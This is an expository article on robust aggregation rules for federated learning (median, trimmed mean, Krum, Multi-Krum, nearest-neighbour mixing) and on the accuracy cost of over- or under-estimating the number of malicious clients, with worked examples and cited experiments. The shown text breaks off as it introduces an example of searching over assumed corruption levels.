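# Robust aggregation in federated learning without clean reference data or a known number of malicious clients

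## How a server combines updates, and what it may know about its clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices, called clients. A central server sends the current model to the clients. Each client improves the model on its own data and returns the change, and the server merges the changes into a new model without seeing the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because photographs and typed messages are useful training data that their owners have good reasons not to upload. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, list predictive text, speech recognition and credit-risk assessment among its later uses.

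The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check whether an update really came from training, and anyone who controls a client can send whatever they like. Robust aggregation aims to combine updates so that the model is still usable when some clients are malicious. Many methods require the server either to hold a small dataset that it trusts or to know how many clients are malicious. A server that has neither must make some other assumption.

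### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, and Fang and colleagues divide each round into three steps:

1. The server sends the global model θ, a vector of d numbers, to all clients or to a selection of them.
2. Each client i trains θ further on its own data, arrives at a local model θᵢ, and sends back the update gᵢ = θᵢ − θ.
3. The server feeds the n updates into an aggregation rule, Agg, and moves the model by the result: θ_new = θ + η · Agg(g₁, …, gₙ), where η is a step size.

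In federated averaging, the original algorithm, Agg is a mean that weights each client by its share of the training examples. Work on robustness mostly weights clients equally, so the server also doesn't have to trust the example counts that clients report. In theoretical papers, the client often sends a gradient (the direction in which the model's error on that client's data rises fastest), and the server steps the opposite way. McMahan and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent when each client takes a single step of gradient descent. The word "update" covers both.

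Averaging separately trained networks can work if they start from the same parameter values. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. In federated learning, the global model gives every client the same starting point. Their paper mentions clients that send corrupted updates but leaves them outside its scope.

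### What a malicious client can do

One malicious client is enough to defeat plain averaging, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Suppose the server averages n updates and the attacker wants the mean to equal some vector U. The malicious client sends n·U minus the sum of all the other updates, which makes the mean exactly U.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, for which five honest clients report 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, a total of 5.2. An attacker who wants a mean of −50 can have a sixth client send −305.2. Unequal weights do not prevent this, since the proof covers every linear combination with fixed non-zero weights. The server could give the malicious client a weight of zero only if it knew which client that was. An attacker who cannot see the other updates will miss the target slightly, but can still move the mean arbitrarily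 far by sending a large enough number.

In an untargeted attack, attackers want to lower the model's accuracy in general. In a backdoor attack, which Fang and colleagues call "targeted", they want it to err only on inputs they choose, so that an operator who checks overall accuracy sees nothing wrong. One method is label flipping, in which malicious clients swap the labels on their own data and then train as instructed. In the Trim attack, they instead skip the training and compute updates designed to exploit particular aggregation rules. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few malicious machines sending moderate values are hard to detect and can still do significant damage.

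The literature also calls malicious clients "Byzantine", after the Byzantine generals problem in distributed computing, and most of it shares one threat model. The server is honest and sees each client's update individually. If encryption let it see only the sum, it could not sort or compare updates, and none of the usual robust rules would run. Malicious clients may send any vector in any round, collude, know the aggregation rule and see the honest updates before choosing their own. Fang and colleagues argue that this worst case can occur, because a server may publish its rule and an attacker may eavesdrop on the connections. The attacker may take over real devices or register fake clients, but cannot tamper with the server.

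### Honest updates differ too

If all honest clients sent nearly the same vector, the server could discard whatever stood apart. In practice they do not. A phone's data reflect one person's habits, so training pulls the shared model in a different direction on each phone. This is heterogeneity. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure it with a number G² such that, for every model θ,

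(1/|H|) · Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G²

Here H is the set of honest clients, ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the gradient of client i's loss (its error on its own data), and ∇L_H(θ) is the average of the honest gradients. G² bounds the mean squared difference between an honest client's gradient and that average. If G is zero, every honest client sends the same gradient.

If two malicious clients that each report 10 join the five honest clients above, the mean of all seven values is 3.6, while the honest mean is 1.04. The same seven values could also arise if the two clients reporting 10 were honest but had unusual data, and the malicious clients were the one that reported 0.9 and one of those that reported 1.0. The honest mean would then be 4.66. The server could not distinguish these cases from the values alone, even if it knew that exactly two clients were malicious. The variance among the honest clients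 is about 0.01 in the first case and about 19 in the second, so discarding the 10s relies on the assumption that honest clients resemble each other.

More training does not remove this difficulty. Building on earlier work by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, Allouah and colleagues state a lower bound on the squared length of the average honest gradient at the final model. This quantity is zero when no small step can improve the model. With f malicious clients out of n, no algorithm can guarantee a value below the order of (f/n)·G², where G measures how much the honest clients disagree.

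### Medians and trimmed means

Papers on aggregation often use f for both the actual number of malicious clients and the number assumed by a rule. Here, f is the actual number, and f̂ is the assumed number, a setting that somebody has to choose for the server.

The coordinate-wise median has no such setting. For each of the d coordinates, the server lines up the n values that the clients sent and takes the middle one:

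[Median(x₁, …, xₙ)]_k = median of [x₁]_k, …, [xₙ]_k

In the example, the sorted values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 and 10, and the median is 1.1. It would still be 1.1 if the malicious clients sent ten million. While honest clients are in the majority, the median always lies between two honest values. The attackers still have some influence, since they move the median from 1.0, its value for the five honest clients alone, to 1.1.

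The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also treats each coordinate separately. The server sorts the n values, drops the f̂ smallest and the f̂ largest, and averages the rest:

[TrimmedMean(x₁, …, xₙ)]_k = (1/(n − 2f̂)) · Σ_{j=f̂+1}^{n−f̂} x₍ⱼ₎

where x₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest value in coordinate k. With f̂ = 2 the server drops 0.9 and one 1.0 at the bottom and both 10s at the top, and averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The result is again 1.1. Because the rule cuts equally at both ends, two honest values went out with the malicious ones, and the answer ended up slightly above the honest mean. Yin and colleagues write the setting as a fraction β of the clients. The usual guarantee requires f̂ to be at least f and below n/2, as *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) records.

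The trimmed mean requires choosing f̂, while the median needs no setting. One reason to use the trimmed mean anyway is its error bound. Yin and colleagues prove bounds for both methods when all clients' data come from the same distribution. For strongly convex losses, which are roughly bowl-shaped, their bound for the trimmed mean matches the best rate that any algorithm can reach. Their bound for the median has an extra term and matches that rate only when each client holds at least about as many examples as there are clients. McMahan and colleagues expect federated learning to involve far more clients than examples per client, so the trimmed mean has the theoretical advantage in the setting that federated learning was designed for.

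The geometric median treats each update as a single point instead of going coordinate by coordinate. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

GeometricMedian(x₁, …, xₙ) = the y that minimises Σᵢ ‖y − xᵢ‖

Minimising the squared distances would give the ordinary mean, so the whole gain in robustness comes from not squaring them. A distant update then has no more influence than a near one. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the same as the median, so the example gives 1.1 again. With more parameters, the two can differ. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), and the model does not change. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is also the mean.

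The formula for the geometric median does not contain f̂, but an algorithm that uses the median may still need it. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) split the gradients into batches, average each batch, and take the geometric median of the averages. A single malicious client can corrupt its batch's average, so there must be more than twice as many batches as malicious clients to guarantee that most averages are uncorrupted. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the server knows the number of malicious clients, arguing that the server can estimate it from records of past failures.

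### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues instead have the server select one of the updates it received. The obvious rule, choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, withstands a single malicious client, but two can defeat it by working together. In the seven-client example, suppose one attacker sends 10 and the other sends 54.8 solely to bring the mean of all seven values to exactly 10. The server then chooses the first attacker's 10, because the mean minimises the sum of squared distances.

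Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose instead, leaves distant updates out of the sum. They published it at the NIPS conference in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). The server proceeds as follows:

1. For each update xᵢ, find the n − f̂ − 2 other updates nearest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The total is the score s(i).
3. Output the update with the lowest score.

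With n = 7 and f̂ = 2, each update has three neighbours. In the original example, where both attackers send 10, the two updates of 1.0 score 0.02 each, 1.1 scores 0.03, 0.9 scores 0.06 and 1.2 scores 0.09. Each 10 scores 156.65, because its three nearest neighbours are the other 10, at distance zero, and the distant 1.2 and 1.1. Krum outputs 1.0. Krum can still select a malicious update, but only if that update lies about as close to its neighbours as honest updates lie to theirs, and at most f − 1 of those neighbours can be malicious. The proof requires 2f̂ + 2 < n, which seven clients only just satisfy with f̂ = 2. It also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, so it does not cover heterogeneous data.

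Krum discards all the updates except one, wasting most of the honest clients' work. Blanchard and colleagues therefore suggest running it m times, removing the selected update each time, and averaging the m selected updates. They also mention a faster version, in which the server computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores, but they leave its proof open. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define Multi-Krum in this faster form and give what they describe as the first proof that it is robust, nine years after the rule appeared. They say practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum. Their version counts one more neighbour per update than the original. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) contains the same change, which raises the tolerable number of malicious clients from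 below (n − 2)/2 to below n/2.

With m = n − f̂ = 5, Multi-Krum averages the five honest values and returns 1.04. It excludes the attackers' updates here because their value, 10, is far from the honest ones. If they send 1.3 instead, one of their updates scores lower than the honest 0.9 and replaces it in the average. Multi-Krum then returns 1.12, which is slightly farther from the honest mean than the plain mean of all seven updates, 1.11.

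| Rule | Where f̂ enters | Result when two of seven clients send 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | nowhere | 3.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | nowhere | 1.1 |
| Geometric median | nowhere | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, f̂ = 2 | values dropped at each end | 1.1 |
| Krum, f̂ = 2 | number of neighbours | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, f̂ = 2, m = 5 | number of neighbours, upper limit on m | 1.04 |

Heterogeneity changes this, as Allouah and colleagues show with a simple case. Suppose five honest clients report −1, five report +1, and one malicious client also reports +1. The honest mean is 0, but the extra +1 tips the median to +1, and the geometric median and Krum also give +1. The trimmed mean with f̂ = 1 gives 0.11, and Multi-Krum with m = 10 gives 0.2. Nobody could identify the attacker from these updates, since its update is identical to five honest ones. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum stay closer to the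 honest mean when honest clients disagree because they average many updates, but both need f̂.

### Four cases of server knowledge

What a server can do depends on whether it has clean data and whether it knows f, the number of malicious clients. Clean data is a dataset the server trusts, usually small and similar to the clients' data. The server can use it to compute its own update and compare the clients' updates against that. FLTrust, the best-known defence of this kind, weights each client's update by how well its direction agrees with that of the server's update, and has no setting for f. Zeno, a rule by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, uses both clean data and f. The server scores each update mainly by how much it lowers the loss on the clean data, drops a preset number of the lowest-scoring updates, and averages the rest.

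| | Server knows the number of malicious clients | Server does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Server has clean data | Zeno | FLTrust |
| Server has no clean data | Krum | Coordinate-wise median |

These places reflect what each rule needs as input. A server can run Krum with a guess for f̂, though a wrong guess has drawbacks. The median is in the last cell, but it still depends on an assumption about the attackers. It fails once they hold a majority, so a server that relies on it assumes that f is below n/2. Allouah and colleagues make the same assumption for every rule they study, because no algorithm can give a general guarantee at n/2 or above in their setting, where the server has no data of its own.

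## Why the number of malicious clients is unknown, and what a wrong guess costs

The trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum all need a value for f̂ before training starts. The server cannot reliably tell malicious clients from honest ones with unusual data, so somebody has to guess. If the guess is too low, attackers may be able to change the model however they like. If it is too high, the model gets worse even when nobody attacks.

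### Fake clients, patient attackers and random selection

If anyone can register a client, f depends on how many identities an attacker creates. Ten thousand registered clients may belong to ten thousand people, or to nine thousand people and one attacker who runs a thousand copies of the client software. The attacker can also add copies after the operator has chosen f̂.

Chen, Su and Xu suggested estimating f from past failures. This is reasonable for machines that break down at a steady rate, but an attacker can train honestly for a hundred rounds, leaving no sign of malice in the records, and then attack in the next round.

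Random selection adds a difficulty that remains even if the server knows exactly what share of all its clients is malicious. A system with a very large number of clients asks only a few of them to train in each round, so f changes from round to round. Suppose 10% of a very large population is malicious and the server draws 20 clients. The chance that exactly k of them are malicious is

P(f = k) = C(20, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

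where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k clients out of 20. The mean is 2, but the spread around it is wide:

| Malicious clients among the 20 | Share of rounds if 10% of the population is malicious | Share of rounds if 30% is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 67.7% | 3.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 28.0% | 20.2% |
| 5 to 9 | 4.3% | 71.5% |
| 10 or more | under 0.001% | 4.8% |

If 10% of clients are malicious, a server that sets f̂ to 2, the average number per round, guesses too low in almost a third of rounds. With f̂ = 4, the guess is still too low in 4.3% of rounds, or about 22 in a training run of 500. To be 99% sure that f never exceeds f̂ in 500 rounds, the server needs f̂ = 9, the highest value below half of the 20 clients in a round. The trimmed mean then keeps only the two middle values in each coordinate, so it equals the median.

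When 30% of all clients are malicious, no setting is high enough. Half or more of the clients sampled for a round are malicious in 4.8% of rounds, or about 24 in a run of 500. No aggregation rule can give a general guarantee in those rounds, and one such round may be enough to ruin the model. Most rules assume an honest majority in every round, which is therefore a stronger assumption than an honest majority among all clients.

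Yi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning*, conclude that a fixed f̂ fits this situation badly, and their method, FedRA, estimates the number of malicious clients in each round. They also distinguish between experiments where every round contains the same number of malicious clients and experiments where only the total is fixed and the number per round depends on which clients are sampled. They regard the second kind as closer to real federated learning with many devices, and treat results from the first as an upper limit on how well a defence can filter out malicious updates.

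An operator who takes a value of f from the research literature may get one that is too high. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) examined poisoning attacks on federated learning in production, that is, in systems with real users. In the first version, from August 2021, they objected that earlier work often assumed impractically high percentages of compromised clients and gave attackers unrealistic capabilities. If they are right, operators who copy f̂ from published experiments will usually overestimate f, which can do harm.

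### The same guess under two readings of the data

In the seven-client example, the updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 and 10. If both 10s come from attackers, the server should aim for the mean of the other five, 1.04. If all seven clients are honest, it should aim for 3.6. The trimmed mean gives the same answer in both cases, since it depends only on the updates and on f̂:

| f̂ | Trimmed mean | Error if the 10s are malicious | Error if everyone is honest |
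|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 2.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 1.82 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.06 | 2.5 |

With f̂ = 1, the server drops 0.9 and one of the 10s, then averages the remaining values, including the other 10, to get (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2 + 10) / 5 = 2.86. This is far from the correct value under either reading.

The two kinds of error are not equally dangerous, though. If the attackers replace 10 with ten million, the result for f̂ = 1 rises to about two million, while the results for f̂ = 2 and f̂ = 3 stay at 1.1. Attackers cannot increase the error in the last column this way, because it comes from honest clients whose data really differ.

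### A measure of robustness

To compare these errors in general, theorists need a measure that takes the disagreement between honest clients into account. The usual one is (f, κ)-robustness, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*. An aggregation rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖Agg(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

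where x̄_S is the mean of the updates in S. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and that mean. The sum on the right, divided by the size of S, is the variance of the updates in S. A small κ means that the output stays close to the honest mean whenever honest clients roughly agree.

The inequality has to hold for every set S because the server does not know which n − f clients are honest. With n = 7 and f = 2, one possible S contains the five low values. Their mean is 1.04 and their variance is 0.0104. The median of all seven values, 1.1, has a squared error of 0.0036, about 0.35 times the variance. Another possible S contains 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and both 10s. Its mean is 4.66 and its variance is 19, so the median's squared error is larger, at 12.7, but is only 0.67 times the variance. On the first set, the plain mean's squared error is about 630 times the variance. Attackers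 can raise that ratio without limit, so no κ is large enough for the plain mean once f is 1 or more.

A rule that satisfies the definition for one κ also satisfies it for every larger κ, so proving that some κ works does not show how robust the rule is. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ that works, which is the worst ratio over all possible updates and all sets S. They prove that no rule has a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). For seven clients and two attackers, this limit is 2/3, so the median's ratio of 0.67 in the example does not indicate a weakness specific to the median.

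The coefficient κ also affects the trained model. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) proves that with an (f, κ)-robust rule and a suitable step size, the average squared length of the honest gradient over the training run eventually falls to at most 90κG², where κ measures the robustness of the rule and G² the disagreement between honest clients. The factor of 90 is generous, but more rounds shrink every term in the bound except this one. The paper mainly studies how κ changes when f̂ differs from f.

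### When the guess is too low

If f̂ is below f, there may be no κ at all. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove this with the trimmed mean. Let the n − f honest clients all send 0 and the f malicious clients all send 1. The rule drops f̂ of the 1s at the top and f̂ of the 0s at the bottom, which leaves f − f̂ of the 1s in the average. Its output is

(f − f̂) / (n − 2f̂)

which is above zero. The honest clients agree perfectly, so their variance is zero, and the definition requires the output to be exactly 0. No value of κ can repair that, because κ times zero is still zero.

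The damage can also build up over a training run. In a second proof, every honest client has the same loss, w²/2, for a model with a single parameter w. This is an easy case for training because there is no heterogeneity and every honest client's loss is lowest at w = 0. In each round, the malicious clients report a value of w far above the honest ones, and they increase it from round to round. Some of their reports survive the trimming and pull the global model to at least t · (f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂) in round t. With 16 clients, four of them malicious, and f̂ = 3, this bound is t/10, so w is at least 10 after 100 rounds and keeps moving away from the minimum. A smaller constant step size does not prevent this.

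These statements describe what can happen under some rule that has a guarantee for f̂ attackers. They do not show that every rule fails as soon as f exceeds f̂ by one. In the seven-client example, Krum with f̂ = 1 still returns 1.0, because the updates of 1.0 each have four honest neighbours close by, while each 10 has only the other 10. Multi-Krum with f̂ = 1 and m = 6 fails in the same situation because it averages six of the seven updates, including at least one 10, and returns 2.53. An operator who underestimates f may still get a good result, depending on the rule and the attack, but the guarantee no longer applies.

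### When the guess is too high

Overestimating the number of malicious clients is safe in one respect, because Chen, Zhang and Huang show that a rule robust to f̂ malicious clients is also robust to any smaller number, with the same κ. When there are fewer malicious clients than expected, or none, κ improves only up to a point, and an example with two groups of clients shows why.

Let n − f̂ clients send 0 and the remaining f̂ clients send 1. A rule that is robust to f̂ malicious clients has to allow for the possibility that all the 1s are malicious. In that case the honest clients agree perfectly on 0, and the rule must return exactly 0. Now suppose that the 1s are in fact honest, and that the f malicious clients are among those that sent 0. The 1s then make up a share p = f̂/(n − f) of the honest updates. The honest mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so κ must be at least

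p² / (p(1 − p)) = p / (1 − p) = f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

The lower bound in Chen, Zhang and Huang's paper applies to every rule that has a guarantee for f̂ malicious clients, and it increases with f̂. With 16 clients and no attackers, it is 0.07 for f̂ = 1, 0.33 for f̂ = 4 and 0.78 for f̂ = 7. With four attackers, it rises from 0.5 for f̂ = 4 to 1.4 for f̂ = 7.

The same construction carries over to training. Take 16 honest clients, so f = 0, and a rule with f̂ = 4. Twelve clients have a loss that is lowest at w = 0, and four have a loss that is lowest at w = −1. All the losses are parabolas of the same shape:

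- for 12 clients, L(w) = c · w²
- for 4 clients, L(w) = c · (w + 1)²

The average of the 16 losses is lowest at w = −4/16 = −0.25, so plain averaging would take the model there. But the 12 clients send identical updates whatever the current model is, and a rule that tolerates four malicious clients must return exactly that update, because the other four might be attackers. Those four therefore have no effect on the model, which converges to w = 0 if the step size is small enough.

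At that point the squared gradient of the average loss is 0.25c², while G² is 0.75c². The remaining error is thus one third of G², and f̂/(n − f − f̂) gives the same fraction. More rounds will not reduce this error, and neither will a better aggregation rule, since any rule with the required guarantee would return the same update.

In this example, the server could not have detected its mistake, because four clients that agree with each other and differ from everyone else look the same whether they are attackers or, say, the only users who write in a minority language. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) give a general warning in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives. The higher f̂ is, the larger the minority a rule must be able to ignore.

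### The price when nobody attacks

Most systems will go long periods without an attack, so a rule's error in those periods deserves separate attention. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, note that almost no earlier theory covered this. They prove that a rule's worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers it can tolerate, and they prove matching lower bounds for gradient descent with such a rule. They assume each client takes one gradient step per round. Chen, Zhang and Huang extend the analysis to several steps and to any f up to f̂.

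The results for particular rules also cover rules that do not take f̂ as a setting. When nobody attacks, the trimmed mean has a coefficient of f̂/(n − f̂), which equals the lower bound, so no rule with the same tolerance has a better worst case. The coordinate-wise median has the same coefficient as a trimmed mean with the highest possible f̂. For 16 clients that is 7/9, or 0.78, compared with 0.33 for a trimmed mean with f̂ = 4. The geometric median's coefficient is 1. An operator who picks the coordinate-wise median to avoid guessing f is in effect choosing the largest guess, and the larger coefficient applies in every round.

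Robust rules can also slow training. Because Krum outputs a single update, it loses the benefit of averaging many noisy gradients. According to *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019), it may need up to n times as many steps as plain averaging when no client is malicious, or 16 times as many with 16 clients. The ideal rule in that paper would use all n − f honest updates and need only n/(n − f) times as many steps. The slowdown comes from how many updates a rule discards, and it is smaller for Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean because they average what they keep.

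### How close a rule can get: nearest-neighbour mixing

The lower bound f̂/(n − f − f̂) would be of little use if real rules were much worse. When f̂ equals f, the standard guarantees for the median, the geometric median and Krum are indeed worse. Their κ stays at 4 or more even when f̂ is a tiny fraction of n, while the lower bound goes to zero. Chen, Zhang and Huang close the gap, up to a constant factor, with nearest-neighbour mixing, a step that Allouah and colleagues designed to run before the aggregation rule:

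1. For each update xₖ, find the n − f̂ updates nearest to it, counting xₖ itself.
2. Replace xₖ with the mean of those n − f̂ updates.
3. Apply Krum, the median or another robust rule to the n means.

In the seven-client example with f̂ = 2, each honest update has the five honest updates as its nearest neighbours, so mixing replaces all five with their mean, 1.04. Each 10 becomes 4.66, the mean of 10, 10, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The median of the mixed updates equals the honest mean of 1.04, compared with a median of 1.1 for the original updates.

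Mixing helps more when honest clients disagree. In the earlier case with five honest clients at −1, five at +1 and one malicious client at +1, the median was +1 and the honest mean 0. With f̂ = 1, mixing replaces each update with the mean of its ten nearest updates, itself included. Each −1 is averaged with four other −1s and five +1s and becomes 0, while each +1 is averaged with five other +1s and four −1s and becomes 0.2. The median of the mixed updates is 0.2. The attacker still determines which group the median falls in, but this has little effect because the groups are now 0.2 apart instead of 2.

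Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that Krum after mixing has κ of at most 84f̂/(n − f − f̂), for any f up to f̂. This bound scales with f̂ and n in the same way as the lower bound, so no rule can improve on it except in the constant. But the constant is large. With 16 clients and f = f̂ = 4, the formula gives 42, while their bound for Krum without mixing is 9, which Bareilles and colleagues have since lowered to about 8.7. By these formulas, the guarantee is better with mixing than without it only when f̂ is below about 7% of the honest clients. Mixing may well help above that point, as it did in both examples, but the proof does not show this.

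Nearest-neighbour mixing still requires a guess, because f̂ determines how many neighbours enter each mean. In the example with 12 clients at 0 and four at −1, the model still settles at 0, because the 12 identical updates are each other's nearest neighbours and mixing leaves them unchanged.

### An experiment with 16 clients

Chen, Zhang and Huang also measured the effect of a wrong guess on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They divided the 50,000 training images equally among 16 clients and trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, with the trimmed mean. In half of the runs all clients were honest, and in the other half four were malicious. They tried every f̂ from 0 to 7 in each case.

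They repeated this at three levels of heterogeneity, set by a parameter α. At α = 0.1, most of a client's pictures come from a few classes, and at α = 10, every client has a fairly even mixture. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent at these two extremes. Random guessing would give 10.

| f̂ | No attackers, α = 0.1 | No attackers, α = 10 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 10 |
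|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 80.24 | 10.01 | 10.01 |
| 1 | 62.28 | 79.45 | 12.85 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 53.01 | 79.63 | 9.17 | 9.85 |
| 3 | 51.87 | 78.28 | 11.46 | 25.70 |
| 4 | 48.47 | 77.93 | 54.58 | 75.80 |
| 5 | 47.25 | 77.67 | 49.83 | 75.77 |
| 6 | 45.27 | 77.91 | 47.65 | 74.35 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 77.87 | 43.69 | 74.02 |

With four attackers, guessing one too few under strong heterogeneity reduces accuracy from 54.58% to 11.46%, while guessing one too many lowers it by less than five points. An operator who is unsure between two values should therefore choose the higher one.

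The accuracy lost to a large safety margin depends almost entirely on heterogeneity. If nobody attacks and clients have similar data, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 lowers accuracy by 2.37 percentage points. The loss is 3.75 points at the middle level of heterogeneity, α = 1, and 22.23 points, a third of the model's accuracy, when heterogeneity is strong. This matches the theory, in which the lower bound on the error is f̂/(n − f − f̂) multiplied by G².

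In the last row, with 16 clients and f̂ = 7, the trimmed mean averages the two middle values in each coordinate, so it is the same as the coordinate-wise median. The median therefore reaches 43.38% under strong heterogeneity and no attack, compared with 65.61% for plain averaging.

The attack in this experiment was weak because each malicious client uploaded random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero and did not try to exploit the trimmed mean or to hide. This probably explains why f̂ = 3 did a little better than f̂ = 2 when clients had similar data. If the random numbers are all much larger in magnitude than the honest values, each one is equally likely to land at the top or the bottom of the sorted list. With f̂ = 3, noise gets past the trimming only when all four malicious numbers land on the same side, which happens in one coordinate out of eight, compared with five out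 of eight for f̂ = 2. Attackers who coordinated could put all four numbers on the same side in every coordinate, and f̂ = 3 would then do no better than smaller values of f̂.

The weakness of the attack also makes the results for f̂ of 4 and above look better than they would against a stronger attack. Under strong heterogeneity with f̂ = 4, the model did better with four attackers (54.58%) than with none (48.47%), although the worst-case bound is higher with attackers. This is probably because trimming removed the noise and four honest values in each coordinate, keeping eight of the 12 honest values, whereas without attackers it kept eight of 16. Attackers who stay within the range of the honest values would escape some of the trimming, which would then remove more honest values. The experiment is good evidence that overestimating reduces accuracy when there is no attack, and that accuracy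 collapses when f̂ is too low. It provides little evidence of how much accuracy a correct f̂ preserves against a capable attacker. It also covers only one aggregation rule and one dataset, and differences of a few tenths of a point between neighbouring rows may be chance.

### Choosing the sample size and f̂ together

A server that draws clients at random can make f more predictable by drawing more of them. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues work out how many it needs. Suppose F of all N clients are malicious, training lasts T rounds, and the server draws n clients per round. With probability at least q, no round contains more than f̂ malicious clients if f̂/n lies between F/N and 1/2 and

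n ≥ ln(T / (1 − q)) / D(f̂/n, F/N)

or if the server simply uses all N clients. Here D(a, b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), a standard measure of how far apart two proportions are. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but it becomes very large if f̂/n is close to the true share F/N. A server with a small sample therefore has to set f̂ far above the average.

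The condition has to hold in every round because malicious clients can control the aggregate in any round that includes more than f̂ of them. If the server draws only one client per round, the first malicious client it draws gains full control of the model.

In one experiment, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues trained for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 15 of them malicious. Their method requires at least 26 clients per round for a 99% guarantee. They set f̂ to 11, although the condition as printed gives 12. A random sample of 26 clients contains 2.6 malicious ones on average, so the server has to prepare for about four times the average number.

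The formula is cautious. By the exact calculation for a very large population with 10% malicious clients, a draw of 20 with f̂ = 9 already gives 99% over 500 rounds. But the exact calculation also leaves a wide margin, which shrinks only as the draw grows:

| Clients per round | Average f | f̂ needed for 99% over 500 rounds | f̂ as a share of the draw | f̂/(n − f − f̂) at the average f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
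| 20 | 2 | 9 | 45% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 24 | 24% | 0.36 |

Drawing five times as many clients cuts the lower bound on κ to about a third, but the server then has to send the model to more clients and collect more updates in each round.

The benefit eventually levels off. In the analysis by Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, the part of the error that more rounds cannot remove is of the order of

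(f̂/n) · (σ²/K + G²)

where σ² is the noise that comes from training on random examples and K is the number of training steps that a client takes before it reports back. Extra steps average out the noise but leave G² alone. A larger draw lowers f̂/n, which can approach F/N but not go below it. Once the draw is large enough to bring f̂/n within a constant factor of F/N, a further increase no longer changes the order of the error. With 1,000 clients, a fifth of them malicious, and 500 rounds, this point comes at a draw of about 200. If only 150 clients exist and 10% are malicious, the formula asks for more clients than there are, and the server should use them all.

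Their experiments confirm that the server can draw too few clients. With 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, they trained a network to recognise handwritten characters and set f̂ to half the number of clients drawn, rounded down. They applied nearest-neighbour mixing and then the trimmed mean, one of the strongest combinations available, but training still failed whenever the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round.

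All these calculations require F, or at least an upper limit on it. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that the server knows such a limit and consider it essential for tight guarantees. Their method computes a safe setting for each round from a known share of malicious clients in the population, but it cannot determine that share. An attacker who registers fake clients can also raise F above the limit without the server noticing.

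## How far a server can adapt to an unknown number, and where that stops

So far, someone has fixed f̂ before training starts. A server can instead try several values of f̂ on the same updates and compare the results. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, prove that this is nearly as accurate as knowing f, provided the server knows how large its error can be for each value of f̂. Their result applies to statistical estimation in general, where an algorithm estimates a quantity such as a mean from samples, some of them corrupt. In one round of federated learning, the samples are the updates and the quantity is the honest mean. They leave open whether the approach extends to gradient descent as a whole.

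### Searching over assumed levels

Let β = f̂/n be the assumed share of malicious clients, and x_β the output of a robust rule at that setting. The method needs an error bound e(β), which may grow with β but not shrink. Whenever β is at least the actual share, x_β must lie within e(β) of the true value x. If β is too low, x_β can be anywhere. The server then takes three steps:

1. Run the rule once at each level β on a short list.
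2. For each level, check whether x_β lies within e(β) + e(β′) of x_β′ for every higher level β′ on the list.
3. Output x_β for the lowest level that passes this check.

Here is an example with four levels:

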